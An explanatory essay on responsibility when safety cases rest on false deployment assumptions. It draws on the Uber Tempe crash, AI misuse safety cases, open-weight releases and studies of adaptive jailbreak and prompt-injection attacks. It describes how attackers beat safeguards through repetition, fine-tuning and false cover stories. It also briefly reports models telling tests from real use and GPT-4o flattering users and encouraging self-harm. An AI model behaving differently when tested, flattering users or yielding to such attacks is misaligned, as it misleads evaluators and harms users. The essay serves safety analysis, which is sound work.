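# Who is responsible when a safety argument fails because its deployment assumptions were unrealistic

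## What does a safety argument assume about the world it will be used in?

A safety argument is a reasoned case that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to write them for their models. Each argument makes assumptions about who will use the system, what they will try to do with it, and what else will be happening around it. When an assumption turns out to be false and people are harmed, responsibility can be disputed, because the company can reply that its argument was sound given its assumptions, even though the victims never agreed to them.

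### A crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

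The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph. The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second because the company worried about false alarms and expected the operator to step in.

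Uber's case for running this car on a public road was that the operator would catch the software's mistakes. That was probably true as long as the operator was paying attention. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB called that kind of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

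A second condition was built into the software, which gave vehicles and bicycles a "goal", meaning an expected direction of travel, but gave none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. According to an earlier NTSB document quoted by Fortune (2019), the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That is a little too strong, since the final report adds that the software could still predict jaywalking by someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. Even so, the design was poorly suited to a world in which people, as the NTSB noted, "regularly cross streets outside a crosswalk".

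### Safe for what, and where

Uber's safety argument was implicit in its design and operating rules. A safety case puts such an argument in writing. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating ...". By this definition, a claim that a system is safe is incomplete unless it specifies what the system will be used for and where.

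The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a handbook for drawing safety cases as diagrams, supplies most of the settled names for the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement the author presents as true. An argument is a connected series of claims leading to an overall claim, and evidence (test results, analyses, records) supports the lowest claims. Context defines the scope of a claim. An assumption is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", which the author makes without offering support. An assumption attached to a claim covers the whole argument beneath it, so the author need not repeat it. Someone who reads only a test result near the bottom may therefore never see an assumption that the result's relevance depends on.

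A deployment assumption is a condition about users, attackers or surroundings that must hold for the safety claim to follow from its evidence. The surroundings can include other machines. For example, the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* lets an author record that system A is safe given that system B is in a certain configuration. For AI models, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, say the author should state how long the case remains valid, which uses it excludes (such as medical diagnosis), and what it assumes. It might assume that a safeguard will resist jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. They add that the developer may need to explain how it will prevent the excluded uses.

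This is harder for a general-purpose model than for a car on a mapped route. Buhl and colleagues concede that assessing every risk scenario for such a model is virtually impossible. Habli and colleagues object that most safety cases for the most capable models examine what the model can do in isolation from any particular deployment. They point out that a model cannot help build a biological weapon without a person who wants one and has the means to use what the model supplies. A safety argument that leaves out the deployment environment therefore still depends on unwritten assumptions about it.

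Unwritten assumptions can go unnoticed through a great deal of successful operation. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding, and so many did so at once that a backlog built up and some had to wait. Fortune (2025) relayed local reports of robotaxis "blocking intersections", and Waymo suspended its service.

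Waymo wrote that its procedure had been "effective during smaller outages", as one would expect if it relied on an unstated assumption that few cars would need help at the same time. A comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that an approach that treats each vehicle as independent may not work well for untangling them. Testing one car at one dark junction, however many times, would not have exposed either problem.

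### Assumptions, requirements and conditions of use

Uber's argument depended on the operator watching the road and on pedestrians crossing at crosswalks. The operator bears the burden of meeting the first condition, and pedestrians bear the second.

An assumption is something the author takes as true but nobody is responsible for making true. The author must give good grounds for it, and the reviewer should ask for them, a task Buhl and colleagues explicitly give reviewers. Uber's treatment of pedestrians away from crosswalks worked as an assumption. Herzberg bore the risk that it was false, though she had no part in making it and no way to learn of it.

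A requirement is something that a particular party must make true. For example, Uber was responsible for ensuring that its software was used only on routes the company had mapped in advance. It met this requirement by programming the software to engage only on those routes, so an operator could not use it on an unmapped street.

A condition of use is an instruction that users must follow, though they may be unable to. Uber ruled out testing in heavy rain or snow but left it to the operators to observe the limit. It also told them to monitor the road, with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue that a duty should be clear, fit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not clash with the party's other duties. They give the instantaneous takeover of a self-driving car as an example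 of a duty that fails these tests. An operator who sits alone for hours monitoring a machine that seldom errs, ready to take over within a second or two, has a similar duty. After the crash, Uber in effect took on part of this duty itself by putting two people in each car and installing a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

The same condition can be an assumption, a claim the developer must support, or a requirement placed on the customer. Suppose a developer's safety case for a biology model depends on only vetted laboratory staff having access. The developer can assume this, build an identity check and show that it works, or require the customer by contract to restrict access. The evidence about the model is identical in each case, but if a stranger logs in and does harm, the first question will be, respectively, why the developer believed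 its assumption, why its check failed, or why the customer broke the contract. Courts have long considered how far a manufacturer can defend itself by pointing to the use it intended, including for cars in the American case *Larsen v. General Motors*.

### What a doubtful assumption does to the risk

A safety case often ends in a number, and the number holds only if the assumptions do. Write A for "the deployment assumption holds", and read the upright bar as "given that". The overall probability of harm is then

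P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

Take an invented case. A developer reports a 0.1% chance of serious harm over a year, on the assumption that nobody outside a group of approved users can reach the system. If outsiders do get in, the chance of harm is 20%. There is a 5% chance that they will. So:

P(harm) = 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00095 + 0.01 = 0.01095

The total risk is about 1.1%, eleven times the reported figure, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the case the developer assumed wouldn't happen. If better engineering halved the 0.1% risk that applies when the assumption holds, the total would fall only to about 1.05%, whereas halving the chance that outsiders get in would lower it to 0.6%. The true risk would stay within twice the reported figure only if the assumption failed no more than about 0.5% of the time. Safety cases also tend to need several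 assumptions at once. If ten independent assumptions are each 99% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is only about 90%.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific estimates of the risk of catastrophe, where A means that the whole argument is sound. In its example, a report estimates the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster given a flawed argument, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A sound argument, in the paper's account, needs an adequate theory, an adequate model of the situation and correct calculations. A false deployment assumption is a fault in the model, so checking the calculations will not reveal it.

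Ord and colleagues accept that a failed assumption can leave the risk lower than stated, but not when the estimate is very small, because almost any other value would be higher. Developers rarely have good figures for P(not A) or P(harm | not A). Ord and colleagues reply that even crude guesses are enough to change how one reads a calculation. That seems right, though a fixed 5% that may be fair for a power cut is less suited to AI misuse, where people looking for a way in will keep trying and the figure rises as they do.

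### Who can be responsible, and in what sense

The developer builds the model and makes the safety claim about it. The deployer uses the model in a product or service. An evaluator from outside the developer tests the model or reviews the argument, and a regulator sets and enforces the rules. Users use the product, and attackers try to make it fail or use it to cause harm. One organisation may hold several of these roles. In Tempe, Uber was both developer and deployer, and there was no evaluator. Arizona did not ask for an application before testing, and the federal safety self-assessment was voluntary. Safety engineers also speak of a duty holder, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as the party that decides whether to accept the risk left over after every precaution or to spend more on reducing it.

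"Responsible" has several meanings, and people who disagree about who was responsible for an accident are often using different ones. Porter and colleagues, who build on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, distinguish four: having caused the harm, deserving blame for it, owing something for it in law (most often compensation), and having the duty to prevent or repair it. *Bad, mad, and cooked (2022)*, a study of military AI, cites a version that phrases the last as "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" Both tenses are needed because that duty continues after the accident. Each sense gives a different list of names for the Tempe crash.

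| Sense | Question | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whose act or omission helped to bring the harm about? | The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Its contributing factors were Uber's safety culture, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight. |
| Blame | Who could have foreseen the harm and chosen otherwise? | The NTSB does not assign blame. Porter and colleagues warn that the nearest human often absorbs blame that belongs further up. |
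| Compensation | Who must pay? | Uber settled soon after the crash. |
| Duty | Who must prevent or repair? | The NTSB addressed recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and the association of state vehicle authorities. |

Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. Many things pass that test, which can include a false assumption. To be blamed, a party must also have been able to act differently and been in a position to foresee what would follow. When a safety argument fails because of its assumptions, most of the dispute is likely to be about foresight, since the author will say that nobody could have expected the world to behave as it did.

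Legal liability has its own rules. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a precondition of it, whereas *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can hold a party vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as it does an employer for an employee. A US statute also separates inquiries into causes from claims for damages by barring the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits over the accidents they describe. Streetsblog USA (2019) reported that prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber or its officials. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Porter and colleagues observe that she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber, which had relied on her to be watching.

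## What must be true for an AI misuse safety case to hold?

A written safety case lets readers look for doubtful assumptions before anyone is harmed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. It does not specify the type of harm, though some of its examples concern pathogens. Several of its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models.

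### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Tests have shown that the assistant in the example would give real help with causing harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer has to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, not that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous. Its top claim is that the expected amount of large-scale harm stays below a threshold while the safeguards are in place. Three claims support this: the assistant could push risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm; it won't push risk over the threshold as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows certain procedures; and the safeguards will stay in place.

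The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, checks customers' identities, uses separate AI models called classifiers to block harmful requests and answers, and bans accounts that keep sending harmful requests. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains its models every 24 hours to resist any known jailbreaks.

To measure how well the safeguards work, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm. A red team, meaning people paid to make the system fail, then tries to get useful answers to them. The testers may word the requests however they like and start with the easiest. Each answer is scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards), and the scores are used to plot each tester's time spent against requests fulfilled. Bans would interrupt the test, so the developer lets the testers continue but adds the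 time they would have lost. A second red team measures that time by trying to get round the identity checks. The developer then merges the curves and extrapolates from them.

The curves alone can't settle whether ten hours or ten weeks of effort is enough to put people off. For that, Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. In slightly simplified notation, the yearly risk is

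risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how many novices would put in an amount of time t, and p(t) is the chance of succeeding after that much time. The developer works this out for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift.

Safeguards enter the model by making everything take longer. Write p₀ for the chance of success with an unprotected assistant and p₁ for the chance with a protected one. If a novice gets through Q requests a day when nothing stands in the way, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes a time E(r), then

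p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

Suppose a novice needs to make 60 requests at two a day, and evading the safeguards adds 40 days in total. On day 70 they have the same chance of success as they would have had on day 30 with an unprotected assistant. The safeguards reduce risk because many people will have given up by then.

The red team supplies only E(r), and the other figures come from expert judgement, helped by tests of what the assistant can do. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six simplifying assumptions, "some of which are false", such as a fixed number of attempts each year. They say the developer can make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

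A risk estimate made before release can also go out of date, since far more people will probe the assistant afterwards. The developer therefore follows three policies. It does not deploy the assistant if the estimated risk is above the threshold. It keeps the red team working during deployment, searching social media and black markets for jailbreaks as a misuser would. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, it must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

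Clymer and colleagues admit that the month is arbitrary, but they test it by simulating the appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer any question as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to act on the answers. They say a month would be too slow if a misuser could cause harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

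### Who can check the assumptions, and who can make them true

The safety case supports several of its assumptions with "expert assessment" but does not specify whether the experts should come from inside or outside the developer. The people who can check an assumption often lack the ability to make it true.

| Assumption | Who could check it | Who could make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers are novices, with little or no relevant experience and under $30,000 | Police, intelligence agencies and experts on the threat; the developer sees only the misusers it catches | Nobody fully, though identity checks may keep some skilled groups out |
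| Red-team members are on average more competent than those novices, with similar resources and good reason to try | An outside evaluator, from the team's hiring, pay and results | The developer |
| The test requests represent what misusers would ask for | Subject experts, including government experts with secret knowledge | The developer, with the experts' help |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | An evaluator with access to both versions | The developer |
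| The assistant behaves in tests as it does in use | An evaluator with deep access to the model, and then only in part | The developer, as far as training methods allow |
| The developer can correct the deployment within about a month | An evaluator or regulator, by watching a drill | The developer, while it controls access |

The developer controls most of these conditions, so they are closer to requirements than assumptions. If the red team was second-rate, or tested stronger safeguards than the ones deployed, the developer failed at something it controlled. Clymer and colleagues, for example, want red-team members to earn large sums for succeeding and to hold no shares in the developer.

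However, the developer can't choose who attacks the assistant. The definition of a novice leaves out skilled individuals and well-funded groups, and the case covers them only by claiming that the assistant wouldn't add much to the risk they pose. Clymer and colleagues also note that people who mean no harm may find and share jailbreaks, which a novice misuser can then copy. The red team therefore has to keep up with the most skilled person who publishes jailbreaks, not just outperform the average novice. Letting the team search for published methods helps once the assistant is in use, but not in the test before release, when no outsider has had a chance to attack it.

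The assumption that models behave the same in tests as in real use has weakened since 2025. Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing, and were unlikely to have goals that favoured helping novices do harm. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model refused more firmly whenever it recognised a test, its safeguards would look stronger than they were, even if it had no bad goals.

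Outside reviewers can check only what a developer gives them. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. This safety case addresses a different danger from misuse, but it is the same kind of document. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment" but did not make clear which teams would use the model or whether this meant all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model. They could point out that a description of the deployment environment was missing, but only DeepMind could supply it.

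### When the estimate of effort is wrong

An invented example shows how much depends on the red team's result. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would like to misuse an assistant. The red team finds that evading the safeguards takes ten weeks, and at that price only 1% of them persist. Each person who persists succeeds 2% of the time. The expected number of successes is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2

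Now suppose that evasion really takes one week, and that 40% persist:

1,000 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 8

Expected successes are 40 times higher. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year rises from about 18% to more than 99.9%. The assistant's capabilities are the same, and the developer was wrong only about effort, perhaps because somebody posted a jailbreak online or used an adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the defence it faces.

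If the developer's threshold is one expected success a year, it will approve a release with an estimate of 0.2 successes a year. But if there is a slightly more than 10% chance that evasion takes one week, the expected number exceeds one. The developer therefore has to be about 90% sure of its red team's finding, and the estimate of 0.2 doesn't show whether the developer is that sure.

A safety case can hold despite a bad estimate if the developer can react in time. Suppose that the ten-week figure is right until a jailbreak appears, and that the developer closes the gap after a month. With attempts spread evenly over the year, expected successes come to (11 × 0.2 + 8) / 12, or 0.85, which is still under the threshold. But if news of the jailbreak doubles the number of would-be misusers during that month, the total is about 1.5. Clymer and colleagues assume in their simulation that a jailbreak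 does not change the rate of attempts, which looks optimistic for a method that anyone can read about. Their simulation is also more lenient than this sum because it allows for the time that misusers need before they can do harm, but that leniency is justified.

How much blame the developer deserves for a failure like this would depend on why the estimate was wrong. If the developer gave the red team too little time or money, it neglected its own task. If someone invented a technique that no competent team would have found, it makes more sense to judge the developer by how quickly it noticed and responded.

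### Does the argument come too late?

Feakins and colleagues list this safety case among work that they think borrows the term from safety engineering without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases justify releasing a system that is already built. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because planes don't crash in tests. For AI, equivalent decisions might include what to leave out of the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning is harder to read. A case that only confirms a decision already made risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety".

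They also want a risk owner, or duty holder. Clymer and colleagues attribute every decision to "the developer" and do not name a person or office to accept the remaining risk. Real companies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chipmaker NVIDIA half marks for defining risk owners because its framework described clear roles and responsibilities but did not say who owned each risk.

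The best reply to the critique was published before it. Clymer and colleagues had already described a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and two of their three policies apply after release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one path among several and says developers may need to keep revisiting their assumptions as threats change. When AISI announced its wider programme, it wrote of "sketching" safety cases for models more advanced than those that existed at the time. On this view, a sketch of the safeguards can leave out how the developer trained the model and still form part of a fuller case. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they think the testing methods in this literature could be an important part of evaluating AI safety.

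In principle, the reply works after release. A continuing safety case needs someone to feed incidents back into it, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research finding that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often lack a system for doing this. The reply is weaker on the period before release, because nearly all the safeguards in the example are built around a finished model. Filtering the training data appears only in an appendix, as a method of uncertain value. The reply also leaves open who accepts the remaining risk.

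### What changes when a developer releases the weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own machines. Clymer and colleagues wrote about an assistant that runs under its developer's control, and they leave open-weight models out of scope. They expect the safeguards to stay in place partly because nobody outside the developer seems likely to have both the motive and the means to remove them, which is no longer true once the weights are public.

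Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users of an open-weight model can trivially disable any safeguard outside the model itself, and that the developer cannot monitor every user or take back the copies. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

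After release, the developer can therefore no longer rely on identity checks, classifiers, bans or daily patches, or keep its promise to correct the deployment within a month. The assistant is still trained to refuse, but people can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. In the invented example above, the time needed for evasion could fall well below one week, and the developer could not raise it again.

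The developer's argument must also cover users who are not novices. In a joint framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the developer's. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which an ordinary user can then download and run.

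So the developer must instead argue that the model would not be too dangerous even if a capable attacker removed its safeguards and trained it to do harm. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, more than thirty times what Clymer and colleagues allow a novice. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, with little loss of ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with web access, and another on puzzles from hacking competitions.

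The benchmark was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. The two scored about the same on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. Neither the hacking version nor o3 completed any task on simulated computer networks without hints. Another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

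This argument holds only if OpenAI's attempt to make the model dangerous came close to the best that anyone will ever manage, though it doesn't need identity checks or rapid corrections. Wallace and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it came that close. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might add back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. The tools will also improve for as long as copies of the model exist, while the test stays as it was in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could gradually reach dangerous levels. However, anyone with enough skill and money can repeat the test on the actual weights without OpenAI's permission, which is more than the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could do.

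Feakins and colleagues' insistence on considering the whole life of a system matters most here, because the developer can only make its assumptions true before release. The obvious way to do so is to filter the training data, since fine-tuning can't simply reactivate knowledge a model never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than methods applied after training did. But OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a comparable model trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on how a developer does the filtering. A safety case therefore can't yet assume that filtering will work.

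Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model. They also favour releasing in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This let the company change course at any point before it published the weights.

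They treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a released model to do harm. That person is plainly to blame, but that doesn't clear the developer. By releasing the model, the developer gave up most of its power to repair the damage, so its responsibility depends more on the decision to release, including its grounds for thinking the model would be safe in anyone's hands. It would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the modification. OpenAI's researchers, for example, removed the refusals from gpt-oss themselves before the company released it.

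## How far do real attackers and users differ from the assumed ones?

Many safety claims about AI assume that nobody will try very hard to defeat the safeguards and that everyone else is honest and well. These assumptions are simpler than any in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, and they are usually visible only in the choice of tests. A company that tries each known attack only once assumes that attackers give up after one refusal. If it tests only short exchanges, it assumes that nobody will confide in the model for weeks.

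### Attackers who try again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve published defences. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Others were for prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file to make an AI agent (a model that acts on someone's behalf) act against its user's wishes. For most of the twelve, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

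Those reports mostly relied on static attacks, which are fixed in advance, or on weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues largely kept each defence's original test but replaced the attacker with an adaptive one. For each defence, they used whichever of several automated methods seemed most likely to defeat it. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences add wording to the prompt to keep the model on its user's task. Static attacks on them succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also beat four filters that screen for attacks, three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The team compared human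 attackers with an automated search on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

The results from Nasr and colleagues are strong evidence that the defences can be beaten, but weak evidence of how much effort that takes. They deliberately gave their attackers a large computing budget and, in one case, full knowledge of how the defence worked. A developer could accept every figure and still argue that few real people would make that much effort.

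That reply became harder to make in 2026. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) used a small language model as the attacker, ran it on a single consumer graphics card, and allowed it ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The targets were two small open-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama. The best defence, which adds protective wording to the prompt and then has the model review its own answer, let through 9.7% of fixed attacks on Qwen but 45.0% of adaptive ones.

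Most of that rise came from repetition. In a sample of 100 requests, a fixed prompt beat the layered defence on Qwen on 11 of them. An attacker that read the model's replies beat it on 48, and one that learned only that each attempt had failed still beat it on 41. A developer who relies on the fixed figure is assuming that attackers won't ask ten times, which is much bolder than assuming they lack skill.

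Static scores can also mislead the deployer. On Llama, fixed prompts beat two simpler defences at similar rates, 7.0% and 8.0%. With ten attempts, the rates were 31.3% and 16.3%. A deployer that chose the first defence for its slightly better static score would have relied on an accurate figure but got the defence that repeated attempts beat almost twice as often.

The size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, across several defences for one small model, the most successful attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average when attacks were static and 41.8% when they were adaptive. Adaptive attackers succeeded more often in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), in which Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested 21 defence set-ups for agents that browse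 the web. Attackers who knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to adjust succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

### Stronger defences and what they cost to beat

Those results mostly concern research defences and small models, and the best commercial models resist attacks much better. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies agreed. Static attacks almost never worked on the two models they were tried on. The strongest adaptive method succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, though Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1. A developer therefore can't assume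 that a new version is at least as safe as the version it tested.

Research defences have improved too. *SecOPD* (2026) presents a training method that limited the strongest adaptive attacker to a 9.0% success rate, compared with 94.0% for the same kind of attacker against MetaSecAlign.

| Defence or model | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt-wording defences | as low as 1% | over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
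| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Layered defence on Qwen | 9.7% | 45.0% | Bayoumi and colleagues |
| Layered defence on Llama | 4.0% | 11.7% | Bayoumi and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 8.5% | Franco |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 5.0% | Franco |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | *SecOPD* |

The tests differ, so only the figures within a row are worth comparing. A low success rate per attempt can still mean little protection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. At 0.5%, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate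 influence on the results. But successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so contestants didn't seem to be running out of weaknesses to find.

The contest was also easier than a real attack, because contestants could see the conversation they were trying to hijack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would have to find out. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Bayoumi and colleagues' figures instead understate vulnerability, since a real attacker can try more than ten times.

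A safety case needs to account for the effort an attack takes as well as its success rate, and for some models that effort has risen steeply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models, which is a great improvement but still only one working day for an expert. The institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

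FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using the non-profit's automated tools would spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. This is compatible with Franco's 5.0% for Fable 5, because a model can resist every reusable method tried on it and still give way on one request in twenty. However, the novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can spend up to $30,000, so even the best result doesn't cover that attacker's full budget.

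FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, and says that every weakness it found already has a known fix. If so, a developer whose model can be broken for $58 can't claim that better defences were unavailable.

### Attackers outside the laboratory

Developers' reports show that at least some real attackers are persistent and lie about what they want. Google describes an attacker who asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a compromised system. When Gemini refused, the attacker claimed to be in a hacking competition, got help, and kept using the story for several weeks. Anthropic reports that spies who used Claude for a hacking campaign told it that it worked for a legitimate security firm. A safeguard that relies on users' stated purposes assumes that attackers, the users most likely to lie, will tell the truth.

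Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers about eight months, ending in August 2026. In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets while hiding what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. In another case, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service, and the operator returned within days.

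The virologists also differed from the users assumed in the threat model. Anthropic had aimed its biology filter at novices trying to recreate known weapons, but the people in its five biology case studies were working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and most of their work could equally serve medicine. In two of the cases, which concerned toxins and venoms, the filter left the work largely unimpeded, as designed.

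Technical skill may be a poor way to sort attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity over a year, and scored each for risk. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. An attacker's skill correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the rest of the score. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. But the weak correlation counts against a safety case that covers novices and treats everyone else as a separate problem.

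None of this shows that such people are common. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse". It searched a month of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its safeguards also limited the help available to one researcher who was planning risky experiments on bird flu. Filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks provided little more than clerical help.

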